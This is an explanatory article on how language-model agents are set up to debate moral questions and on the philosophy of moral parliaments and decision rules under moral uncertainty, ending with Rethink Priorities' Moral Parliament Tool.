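# Simulated moral deliberation among language-model agents

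## What a simulated moral deliberation is

A simulated moral deliberation is a procedure in which several running copies of a language model, a program trained to write text, argue about a moral question. The question can range from a family quarrel to a public policy. Each copy has instructions to speak for an ethical theory, a culture, a citizen or a group with a stake in the outcome. The copies read and respond to one another's writing until they vote, agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. Some designs follow the moral parliament, a philosophers' proposal in which delegates of rival moral theories bargain over a decision.

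An agent is a running copy of a language model with its own instructions and its own turn to speak. That language model is the agent's underlying model, and several agents may share one. A persona is a written description of whose view an agent should voice and how. The panel is the set of personas in one deliberation.

### Four theories that agents voice

A consequentialist judges an act only by its consequences. A deontologist judges it by whether it respects moral duties or rules, even where breaking one would bring a somewhat better result. A virtue ethicist starts from character and asks what an honest, kind or brave person would do. A care ethicist starts from relationships and dependence and asks what particular people need from one another.

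These theories often recommend the same thing for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the example of someone who plainly needs help. A utilitarian (the best-known kind of consequentialist) would help because helping produces well-being, a deontologist because helping follows a moral rule such as the Golden Rule, and a virtue ethicist because helping is charitable. The entry adds that any plausible theory addresses consequences, rules and virtues, and that the theories differ in which they treat as basic. So an agent that plays a deontologist but never mentions consequences oversimplifies deontology.

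A theory can also change the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* retells the psychologist Carol Gilligan's account of two children, Jake and Amy, who consider whether a man named Heinz should steal an overpriced drug to save his wife. Jake weighs life against property and says yes. Amy says no, because prison would take Heinz away from his wife, and she expects the druggist to help once somebody explains the situation to him. A ballot that offers only "steal" and "don't steal" would record Amy's no but not her suggestion of talking to the druggist.

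### How one runs

Designers of a simulated moral deliberation begin by choosing a question and a list of permitted answers. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) took both from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Their agents, running on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, could blame the person who posted, the other side, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

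The next step is to set up the panel of agents, usually by writing a persona for each into its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before anything else. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies of debating agents, most of them about mathematics or general knowledge, and found personas built from a background, a personality, a fixed position to defend, or some mixture of these. In more than half of the 151 designs it counted, the agents had no persona beyond the task itself. A moral deliberation usually needs personas, and they must be written with care. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), which describes a system for ethics classes, reports that a model told only to adopt a deontological perspective often gave vague replies. The system's designers therefore turned the theories into characters. Deontology became Hoon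 Park, a philosophy student with a background in political science, and pragmatic ethics became an engineering student with a taste for efficient solutions. Pilot participants found these agents consistent. But a taste for efficiency fits a stereotype of engineers at least as much as it fits pragmatism, and students who argue with that agent cannot easily tell the two apart.

The designers also choose the underlying model. Of the designs that Motger and colleagues surveyed, 81.5% used the same model for every role in at least some runs.

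A language model does not retain the previous turn by itself, so a program copies the agents' replies into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer. Most designs (86.1%) pass the replies on word for word, and a minority summarise them first. The agents may all write at once and see each other's text only afterwards, or they may write one after another, so that the last speaker in a round has read all the others. The protocol is the set of rules for who speaks when, who sees what and when to stop. Sachdeva and van Nuenen tried both orders of speaking, and ended each debate when the agents agreed or after four rounds. Their system prompt told the agents to prioritise finding the correct verdict, and to change their verdict where necessary but never just for the sake of consensus.

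Last, an aggregation rule turns the final positions into one result. Of the 97 designs where Motger and colleagues could identify the rule, 46.4% used a majority vote and 20.6% required everyone to agree. Other designs hand the transcript to a separate judge agent, which decides alone.

### An invented case

Ines's father has dementia, and twice this winter he has walked out of her flat at night. Years ago she promised him that he would never live in a care home. Three agents discuss whether she should keep him with her or move him to one. One agent is a consequentialist, one is a deontologist and one is a care ethicist, and all three run on the same underlying model.

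In the first round, the three agents write at the same time. The consequentialist agent favours moving the father to a care home, because he could freeze to death and Ines is worn out. The deontologist agent favours keeping him at home, because he relied on her promise and can no longer release her from it. The care agent also favours keeping him at home, and asks whether anyone has talked to him about the move on one of his good days. The program pastes all three texts into the prompts for the second round. The consequentialist agent still favours the move but now counts the father's distress as a cost. The deontologist agent still favours keeping him at home. The care agent now favours the move, because a care home two streets away would let Ines eat supper with him every evening. The vote is two to one for the move.

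Before the agents wrote anything, the designers had decided the number of rounds, the voting rule, who was on the panel, and which options it could consider. If they had stopped after one round, the vote would have gone two to one the other way. If they had required unanimity, there would have been no result. No agent represented the father, and the options did not include a night carer, which all three agents might have accepted.

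The care agent's switch is also hard to interpret, because the transcript would look much the same under three possible explanations. The argument about supper may have been a good one. The underlying model may have favoured the move all along and gradually stopped keeping to its persona. Or the model may tend to agree with whatever it has just read.

### Avatars in a smart home

The idea of representing stakeholders inside a machine predates language models. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposed a moral adviser for autonomous devices. Stakeholders such as manufacturers and regulators can't station a person at every device, so each has an "avatar" that argues on its behalf.

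Liao and colleagues give the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. The family, the manufacturer and the law each supply norms in a formal notation. The software builds arguments from these norms and works out which arguments attack which. This leaves two sets of arguments, each free of internal conflict. One concludes that the system should call the police, and the other that it should tell the parents but not the police. To choose between them, the system compares the values each set promotes, using a ranking of six values. When legality ranks first, the system calls the police under one of the two comparison rules that Liao and colleagues consider, while the two sets tie under the other. If the family's autonomy ranks first instead, the system tells only the parents under the first rule.

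So the ranking, which comes from outside the argument, decides the case. Liao and colleagues list who should set it among their open challenges. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes ranking as Jiminy's last resort. In that account, the system first checks whether the arguments already resolve the dilemma, then pools the stakeholders' norms, and applies rules about which stakeholder prevails only if both steps fail.

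### Debate with an answer key, and without one

The loop of writing, pasting and revising comes from separate research that had nothing to do with ethics. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce arithmetic and factual errors. They had copies of gpt-3.5-turbo answer a question, showed each copy the others' answers and asked for a revision, mostly with three agents and two rounds. In one problem, the agents had to work out how many gems a chest holds, given 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answered 225 and another answered 595, which is correct. After reading the second agent's work, the first changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

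On arithmetic, a single agent got 67.0% of the answers right, a majority vote among agents that never talked to each other got 69.0%, and debate got 81.8%. On school mathematics the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, so voting alone accounted for half the gain. The model dates from early 2023, so these numbers are a poor guide to how much debate would help a 2026 model, but the method has lasted. Du and colleagues also saw debates in which every agent began wrong and the group ended right, and others in which the agents settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. They could tell the right conclusions from the wrong ones because each problem came with a correct answer.

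Moral questions have no answer key. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose 1,000 quarrels from a set of 3,272 because human commenters disagreed about them most. A panel that converges on such a case may have reasoned its way to a better view, or it may have reached agreement without improving its view.

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) set up debates among three agents playing the person who formally decides, the person most affected, and a third party. The agents ran on gpt-5.4-nano or GPT-4o, with GPT-4o mini as moderator. When the agents could only argue and pick from a fixed list of actions, 6% of the debates ended in full agreement. When they could also propose their own actions, 9% did. When the moderator proposed a compromise, no agent rejected it outright, but full agreement fell to zero because each wanted a different change. Finally, the moderator combined the requested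 changes into a single proposal and allowed the agents only to accept or reject it. Of the 82 debates that reached this stage, 78 (95%) ended in full agreement.

Cooper and Velásquez take the acceptances as a sign that agents revise their positions once their objections are met. They note that the four rejections among 246 votes came from roles whose interests the proposal damaged. This is some evidence against blind compliance, though four votes are not many. The figures would look the same if language models seldom reject a text that has just granted their requests. There is no answer key to check whether the 95% were right more often than the 6%, so the jump measures only the effect of changing the protocol. Cooper and Velásquez also warn that agreement among agents is not consent by the people they represent.

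Some researchers grade the reasoning instead of the verdict. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, score whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them, attaches reasons to them, reaches a coherent judgment and notices what information is missing. *MoReBench* (2025) has a judge model check answers against a list of criteria. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports the encouraging result that irrelevant noise in a case changed how many features eight models listed but hardly changed the content. A persistent worry is that a model may reproduce the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), following Haas and colleagues, calls the facsimile problem. A panel of agents is especially exposed to this problem because its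 whole output is moral argument.

### Three jobs, three kinds of evidence

Whether the missing answer key matters depends on what the simulation is for.

A simulated deliberation may serve to bring out considerations for people to weigh, in which case its verdict hardly matters. The test is then whether it shows people relevant points they had missed, and whether they could have found those points by simpler means. A single model is a strong baseline. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compares ways out of a dilemma written by people and by models. The human ones scored 66.5 for moral novelty, and GPT-5's scored 91.0. Cooper and Velásquez tested four single models on 100 everyday dilemmas. When the models were told only to think step by step, 15% to 31% of the answers named at most one affected party. A prompt to list the stakeholders cut this to about 1%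 or less. But other models did the counting, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human reader would have found the extra names useful.

A simulation may instead stand in for a population, as a cheap substitute for asking people. An agent playing a Polish pensioner fails at this if real Polish pensioners think otherwise, however well it argues. The only good evidence is a comparison with what the real people say, including how much they differ among themselves. This takes a lot of checking. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) collected moral scores from 20 models for 1,357 country-topic pairs, even though dividing people by country is very coarse.

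The most ambitious job is to decide what to do, and success at the other two would not be enough for it. A panel can raise every relevant point and still weigh them badly, and a perfect copy of public opinion reproduces the public's mistakes. Someone who wants to act on the result has to defend the procedure, including the choice of personas, the rule of one vote each, and the use of a majority. It would also help to show that the result stays the same under changes that should make no moral difference, such as who speaks first. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system, CHAL, that makes one such choice unusually explicit. Its adjudicator's ethical framework is a setting, and the options include care ethics and rule consequentialism (which judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good). Whoever chooses the setting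 still has to defend that choice as fully as anything the agents write.

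## The moral parliament as a way to decide under moral uncertainty

Anyone who wants to act on a deliberation between moral theories has to defend some way of combining them. Philosophers were debating how to do this long before anyone used language models for it. They call the problem moral uncertainty, which means being unsure which moral theory is right, as opposed to being unsure of the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets against malaria. She knows exactly what the nets would do but is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers.

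Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, doubt that moral uncertainty raises a separate question about how to act. On their view, Alice should do whatever the true moral theory requires, even if she is unsure which theory is true. The proposals below all assume that there is also a sensible way to act under that uncertainty.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) use a case called Kira's Dinner to compare such proposals. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence (her degree of belief) among four moral views. Three are utilitarian and differ only in whose welfare counts: humans alone, humans and vertebrates such as pigs, or all animals including clams. The fourth is a flat prohibition on eating pork.

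| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permissible, 0 | impermissible, −50 | impermissible, −50 | impermissible, −100 |
| Clams | impermissible, −1 | permissible, 0 | impermissible, −20 | permissible, 0 |
| Curry | impermissible, −2 | impermissible, −1 | permissible, 0 | permissible, 0 |

The verdicts and credences come from Newberry and Ord. The numbers only illustrate how far each dish might fall short of the best one on each view, and they rest on the assumption that a single scale fits all four.

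### Three rules for ordering dinner

Under My Favourite Theory, Kira follows the theory in which she has the most credence, Human Welfare. She therefore orders the pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. The rule's result also depends on what counts as a single theory. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, who divides the utilitarian share equally among ten variants. Each variant then has 9%, so egoism becomes the favourite, and she may have to do something she is 90% sure is wrong.

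Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, reply that two variants count as one theory if the person is certain that they will never disagree about a case she faces. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the example of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and is 98% sure that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. She is unsure how much more, and has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of this view. Because the versions would disagree in a few rare cases, they count as separate theories, and under the rule she follows utilitarianism.

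My Favourite Option avoids this by adding up the credence for each dish. Kira has 40% credence that pork is permissible, 50% for clams and 30% for curry, so she orders clams, however finely she divides her theories. But the rule ignores how much is at stake. Suppose someone is 51% confident that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. Under My Favourite Option, she should go ahead, even though that would be a grave mistake if she is wrong and holding back would be only a small one if she is right.

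The third rule, Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness, takes stakes into account. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, expressed as a number where the theory allows one. For each option, Kira multiplies each theory's number by her credence in that theory and adds up the results. With the illustrative numbers, pork scores −40, clams −2.4 and curry −1.1, so she orders curry. Newberry and Ord also expect curry, but their case contains no numbers, and the result depends on which numbers are used. If the clams scored −5 under Animal Welfare instead of −20, they would win with a total of −0.9.

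MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule where theories are comparable, largely because it treats moral uncertainty the way standard decision theory treats uncertainty about facts. But the rule needs a common scale, and there is no widely accepted way to convert an absolute ban on pork into units of enjoyment. One proposed fix rescales each theory's numbers so that all the theories have the same spread, and therefore equal influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, show a weakness in this. A grant-maker is choosing between three reasonable applications when a fourth arrives, proposing to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. Funding it is not the best option under any theory. But it scores so badly on the theory that gives rats moral weight that rescaling shrinks the differences between the other three on that theory,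 which can change the choice among them. Measuring the spread only across serious contenders would fix this.

The other standard objection is fanaticism, where a theory that a person hardly believes determines the decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism and has 1% credence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong. One per cent of infinity is still infinite, so he must not lie. But he should also have a little credence in a view on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, and then the calculation has no defined answer. MacAskill and colleagues reply that infinite stakes cause the same trouble when only the facts are uncertain, as with a small chance of an infinitely good heaven, and that whatever solves one problem will probably solve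 the other. This is a fair defence of treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty, but it doesn't tell Doug what to do.

### Delegates who expect a lottery

Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006, developed it with Toby Ord, and sketched it in a blog post in 2009. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom's post, reprinted in the forum discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* (2014), gives the example of someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The few utilitarian delegates give way on most matters in return for getting their way on the ones they think vital. The person might then live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential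 risks. Bostrom admitted that the model was far from complete. It had no rule for setting the agenda and no full account of which threats the delegates may make.

Newberry and Ord propose proportional chances voting, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Each delegate has one vote per motion. Before voting, delegates may trade votes across motions, put forward new options, or agree on a compromise. Under ordinary majority voting, a bloc with 51% of the votes can ignore everyone else, but under this method even ten delegates out of a hundred can give an option a 10% chance of winning, so larger groups have a reason to bargain with them.

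A lottery will sometimes pick an option that almost nobody supports. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, but then choose the option with the most votes. Members of a real parliament would soon notice. We can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know, but this ignorance would be harder to arrange for language models, which may have been trained on the paper.

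The parliament avoids several of the problems described earlier. Ninety utilitarian delegates have ninety votes whether they form one party or ten. A theory doesn't gain delegates by treating every outcome as catastrophic. Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament is better at finding compromises. Suppose one theory scores two options at 10 and 0, another scores them at 0 and 10, and both score a third option at 4. Whatever the person's credences, one of the first two has an expected score of at least 5, so Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness never selects the third. Delegates might well agree on the third option to avoid the one their own theory scores at 0.

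### Counting the votes

For Kira's Dinner, Newberry and Ord imagine 100 delegates, divided into groups of 40, 30, 10 and 20. They expect the parliament to choose curry, since no delegates strongly object to it. They don't count the votes, and a count gives less support to that expectation, because the 20 No Pork delegates accept both clams and curry and the result depends heavily on which they pick.

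| How the delegates vote | Pork | Clams | Curry | Kira eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Pork delegates back clams | 40 | 50 | 10 | clams |
| No Pork delegates back curry | 40 | 30 | 30 | pork |
| As above, and 11 Vertebrate Welfare delegates switch to curry | 40 | 19 | 41 | curry |
| No Pork delegates back curry, and 6 Human Welfare delegates switch to it | 34 | 30 | 36 | curry |

In the second row, pork pie wins because delegates who think eating pork is always wrong vote for curry. They believe the pretended lottery is real, so they expect pork to have a 40% chance whichever other dish they support and have no reason to unite behind clams. Participants in the 2014 forum discussion suggested other voting methods for decisions with more than two options, such as approval voting, where a delegate may support several options. If Kira's delegates approve every dish their theory permits, clams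 win with 50 approvals, which is again the result under My Favourite Option.

Curry wins only if someone persuades delegates who prefer another dish, and it is hard to see how anyone could if dinner is the only thing under discussion. Human Welfare delegates like curry least. On the illustrative numbers, they value any lottery in which curry is at least as likely as pork at −1 or less, but they can expect −0.9 or better without a deal. Vertebrate Welfare delegates prefer clams, and switching their votes to curry would not make pork any less likely.

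A deal for clams is much easier to find. If 29 Human Welfare delegates in the second row of the table switch from pork to clams, and all 30 supporters of curry also switch to clams, then clams have 89 votes and every group expects a better result than before. So on these numbers bargaining leads to clams, whereas Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness led to curry.

Curry could still win if the Animal Welfare delegates had something else to offer, such as their votes on another motion. Newberry and Ord allow such trades but don't say which ones the delegates would make, and Kira's decision depends on that. Where there is no other motion, the stakes can have no effect on the result. The forum discussion describes a single choice between two options, A and B. On one theory A is vastly worse than B, and on a slightly more probable theory A is a tiny bit better. The parliament picks A, because the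 second theory has more delegates and the first theory's delegates have nothing to trade. This is the same recklessness that counted against My Favourite Option.

### Cycles, and how much to decide at once

The parliament's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three theories with equal credence rank three options from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord call this intransitivity a major theoretical defect, and note that My Favourite Option shares it. They also think it may be close to unavoidable for anyone who wants to escape fanaticism. For uncertainty about facts, Nick Beckstead has shown that every approach lets tiny chances of huge payoffs dominate, is too timid about such payoffs, or violates transitivity.

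A related difficulty is how many decisions the parliament should consider at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. Most of the moral stakes lie in the donation under utilitarianism and in the killing under common-sense morality.

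| Jenny's combined choice | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | +10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | +9 | +9 |
| Kill one, fund homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund homeless people | −10 | +10 |

If Jenny takes the decisions together, the second row is an obvious compromise. If she takes them separately, each is an even split, with no second decision to trade against. Under the bargaining rule that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine, she should then toss a fair coin for each. That gives her a one in four chance of both killing someone and funding the homeless, a combination that scores −9 on both theories.

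Newberry and Ord see the same dilemma for the parliament. With narrow decisions, a person can end up with a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series she could have had. A single vote on her whole life would prevent this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and convening the parliament for decisions with real moral stakes and reasonably clear options. This advice is workable, but Jenny could not use it to determine whether she faces one decision or two.

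There is no agreed model for a moral parliament to copy, since real parliaments differ in almost every respect and every voting method has at least one serious theoretical flaw. Newberry and Ord concede that fully specifying a moral parliament may be about as hard as the problem of ideal government. They also show that the idea is flexible enough to include other rules for deciding under moral uncertainty. My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. My Favourite Option is approval voting without deals, and Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness is a parliament where delegates score every option honestly and the highest total wins. This flexibility is useful for comparing the rules, but it also means that we learn little about how someone decided from hearing that they followed their moral parliament, unless they also specify how it works.

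### Replacing the negotiation with a formula

Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, offers a way to calculate what the delegates would agree on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a standard result, the Nash bargaining solution. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what happens if talks fail. For each theory, they take an option's gain over that point and raise it to the power of the person's credence. They then multiply the results together:

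(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here u is the option's score on a theory, d is the disagreement point's score on that theory, and p is the credence in the theory. The option with the largest product wins. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten changes every option's product by the same factor, so the winner stays the same and the theories need no common scale. Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the winner either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

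In Jenny's case, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set the disagreement point at the lowest score on each theory, which is −10 on both. Letting two die and funding extinction-risk work then gains 19 on both theories, for a weighted product of 19. The opposite combination gains 1 on both, for a weighted product of 1. Each remaining option gains nothing on one of the theories, so its product is zero.

The choice of disagreement point matters a lot, but it isn't obvious, because moral theories don't really hold talks that can fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the worst score on each theory, a lottery in which one theory gets its way, and doing nothing. If the worst scores are used, Kira eats clams, because pork is the worst dish on three of her views and curry is narrowly the worst for Human Welfare, so both have a product of zero. If disagreement meant going hungry instead, curry would be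 an improvement for Human Welfare too, and might win.

Many donors who are torn between two causes want to split their money. The formula can justify this, but it also implies that tossing a weighted coin for the whole sum is equally good, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suspect that few of these donors would agree. The formula is also not completely immune to fanaticism, since a theory with very little credence can still win if the disagreement point is disastrous by its rival's standards and nearly harmless by its own. In 2019 they tentatively judged the approach inferior to at least one version of Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness. In the 2024 journal version, they considered it neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

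*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) starts from the donors' wish to split and replaces the parliament with a marketplace, an idea Plant had proposed earlier in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022). Each theory gets a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in it, and may spend that share as it recommends. If no trade would benefit every theory, the money stays split, which gives the disagreement point a clear meaning, at least for money.

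It also allows deals between theories. In one of their cases, Jane is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is a serious harm. Without a deal, half her money would go to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the two would cancel out. Under each theory, this split scores 0 and spending everything on malaria nets scores 3. The Nash solution is to spend all the money on nets.

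Indivisible choices are harder, and for these Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals the person's credence in it. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that tells her to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% in one that forbids it. No deal is possible, so she has a 10% chance of having to push him. One co-author finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They also offer a version in which she takes the action the lottery is most likely to select, much as Newberry and Ord do, but they don't choose between the two versions.

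Kaczmarek and colleagues answer Jenny's problem by defining a person's options as the plans she is able to decide on now. Jenny can settle both of her questions at once, so she should, and she then reaches the compromise. Nobody can settle a whole lifetime at once, so the impossible vote on everything never comes up. But Kira can decide about tonight's dinner alone or about every dinner this month. In a vote on the whole month, the Animal Welfare delegates would have something to trade, and she might eat curry more often than a vote on any single evening would suggest. Kaczmarek and colleagues don't specify exactly what counts as being able to decide.

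## Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool

In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to do the most good with limited money, released the Moral Parliament Tool, a website that applies several of these rules. The user fills a parliament with delegates, chooses a decision rule and picks some charitable projects, and the tool calculates how to divide a budget between them. Each delegate represents a worldview, which here means a moral theory together with an attitude to risk.

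The tool represents each delegate as a list of numbers and doesn't use a language model, so its delegates can't argue, change their minds or propose a project that isn't already an option.

### How a theory becomes a score

A worldview's numbers fall under five headings. "Beneficiaries" covers which creatures matter, and "population" covers whether people alive now matter more than future people. "Effect type" compares preventing bad things with creating good ones, and "value type" covers pleasure and pain, flourishing, and justice. The weights under these four headings run from 0 (no importance) to 1 (full importance). The fifth heading is "risk", and a risk-averse worldview puts extra weight on bad outcomes.

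Each of the 19 invented projects has a corresponding set of numbers. These include the share of its benefits that goes to each group, for example 90% to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. A project's scale is how much good it would probably do if it succeeded, as judged by someone who fully valued all its effects. Each project also has probabilities of achieving nothing, doing far better than expected and backfiring.

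Under each of the first four headings, the tool multiplies every share by the worldview's weight for it and adds up the results. It then multiplies the totals together:

score = scale × beneficiaries × population × effect type × value type

The tool adjusts the scale for the project's odds of success and the worldview's attitude to risk. It multiplies the totals together, so a single zero gives the project a score of zero. If a worldview gives invertebrates no weight, a shrimp charity scores zero under it, however many shrimp the charity helps.

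### Antivirals or vaccine research

*Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, describes a later version for health budgets. It includes full tables of weights, so readers can work through a decision by hand. This version uses six headings, leaves out risk and gives every project the same scale. In one case, a local government has money to spend on COVID-19. Its options include antivirals for severely ill patients and research into a better vaccine. The worldviews include Utilitarian and Rule of Rescue, which puts people in immediate danger first.

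Under the heading for time, Rule of Rescue has a weight of 1 for people in the present and 0 for people in the future. Vaccine research provides a tenth of its benefits to people in the present and the rest to people in the future, so its total is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The other totals work the same way.

| Heading | Utilitarian: antivirals | Utilitarian: research | Rule of Rescue: antivirals | Rule of Rescue: research |
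|---|---|---|---|---|
| How badly off people are | 0.90 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.136 |
| Present or future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Incremental or systemic change | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Age | 0.333 | 0.739 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Saving or improving lives | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Autonomy or well-being | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Score** | **0.300** | **0.665** | **0.310** | **0.002** |

(The first total is 0.90 because the shares for antivirals under that heading add up to 0.9, although they are supposed to add up to 1.)

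Suppose the two worldviews have equal numbers of delegates, and each extra pound does as much good as the last. Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness averages the scores, which gives 0.305 for antivirals and 0.334 for research, so research gets all the money. Maximin, which makes the least satisfied worldview as satisfied as possible, gives about 98.5% to antivirals. Moral Marketplace lets each worldview spend its own share of the budget, so antivirals and research each get half.

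Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the headings as additive, but their results are consistent with the tool multiplying them. If the tool added the six totals, the Utilitarian worldview would favour mask mandates most among the five COVID projects. In a parliament that represented all six of their worldviews equally, mask mandates would then get a sixth of the money under Moral Marketplace, but Clatterbuck and colleagues report that the mandates get none.

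### A parliament of effective altruists

Rethink Priorities also modelled a real community, effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In a 2019 survey of the community, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other kinds of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology.

The designers gave two thirds of the seats to utilitarian worldviews. A quarter of those seats went to negative utilitarianism, the view that avoiding suffering has value but gaining pleasure doesn't. The remaining third went to views further from standard utilitarianism, including a large bloc for Egalitarianism. The designers meant this bloc to represent members who focus mainly on animals. The survey's question about moral views had no such category, so they set the bloc's size using their own judgment. They also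 point out that the survey doesn't show how unsure each respondent was.

The parliament then considered nine projects, three each from global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

| Method | What it funded |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Catastrophe prevention |
| Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
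| Approval voting | Something from every area, but little for standard global health projects |
| Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread of projects |

Ranked-choice voting eliminates the weakest project and transfers its votes until one project has a majority, so it cannot split the money. The last two methods give similar results because the tool's version of Nash bargaining starts from the marketplace split, as in Kaczmarek and colleagues' proposal. These runs assumed diminishing returns, which favour splitting, but the designers found the same general pattern without that assumption.

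Depending on the method, then, the same delegates with the same scores can support only shrimp or a little of nearly every cause. The designers didn't say which method is right. In an online question session, one researcher at Rethink Priorities said the differences were striking, and that choosing between the methods depends on what kind of community effective altruists want to be. Another had become more accepting of causes that had not appealed to them before. This suggests that the tool can show users things they had missed, although people who spent months building it are not typical users.

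### The Cassandra Fund

One of the invented projects, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project and more than ten times that of a shrimp project. Even so, in a parliament with every worldview equally represented, it did poorly under Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting.

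Rethink Priorities then made the scale ten times larger. Many more worldviews favoured the fund, and it did well under Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but still not under approval voting, which ignores extra enthusiasm from delegates who already approve. Some delegates would not approve at any scale, such as those for Person-Affecting Consequentialism, which counts only people who already exist and so gives future people zero weight.

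The scale could easily be off by a factor of ten, because it depends on how long and how happy the future would be, and on how much of that future the fund should get credit for. The designers acknowledge this uncertainty and say they chose default scales that made the worldviews rank the projects in intuitive ways. This is sensible for a teaching tool, but it means that a plausible ranking is no evidence that the tool works. Users can change the scales, and a large enough one puts Artists without Borders first under almost every worldview. The designers conclude that, for the worldviews popular among effective altruists, uncertainty about the facts matters at least as much as uncertainty about morality.

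### What the numbers leave out

The designers discussed the numbers for many hours and found it hard to agree, because many worldviews and projects could plausibly be represented in several ways. The health example shows how much the choice of representation can matter. In its Utilitarian worldview, a benefit to a child counts 0.42 times as much as the same benefit to an adult, and a benefit to an elderly person counts 0.13 times as much. Utilitarians normally count equal benefits equally, whoever receives them. If all three weights are 1, antivirals and vaccine research both score 0.90 for the Utilitarian, and Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness gives all the money to antivirals instead of research.

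Deontology is even harder to express. The tool's Kantian worldview gives full weight to humans and none to animals, counts justice but not pleasure or pain, ranks avoiding harm well above doing good, and is highly averse to risk. This amounts to a preference for projects that produce justice. A Kantian would also ask whether a project deceives or coerces anyone, but the coding can't represent that. Rethink Priorities concedes that deontologists may consider whether an option is permissible instead of how much value it has, and that they might behave differently in a parliament. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that simply subtracting from a score is the wrong way to model an absolute prohibition. They see promise in philosophical work that expresses deontology as utilities, but their version doesn't include it.

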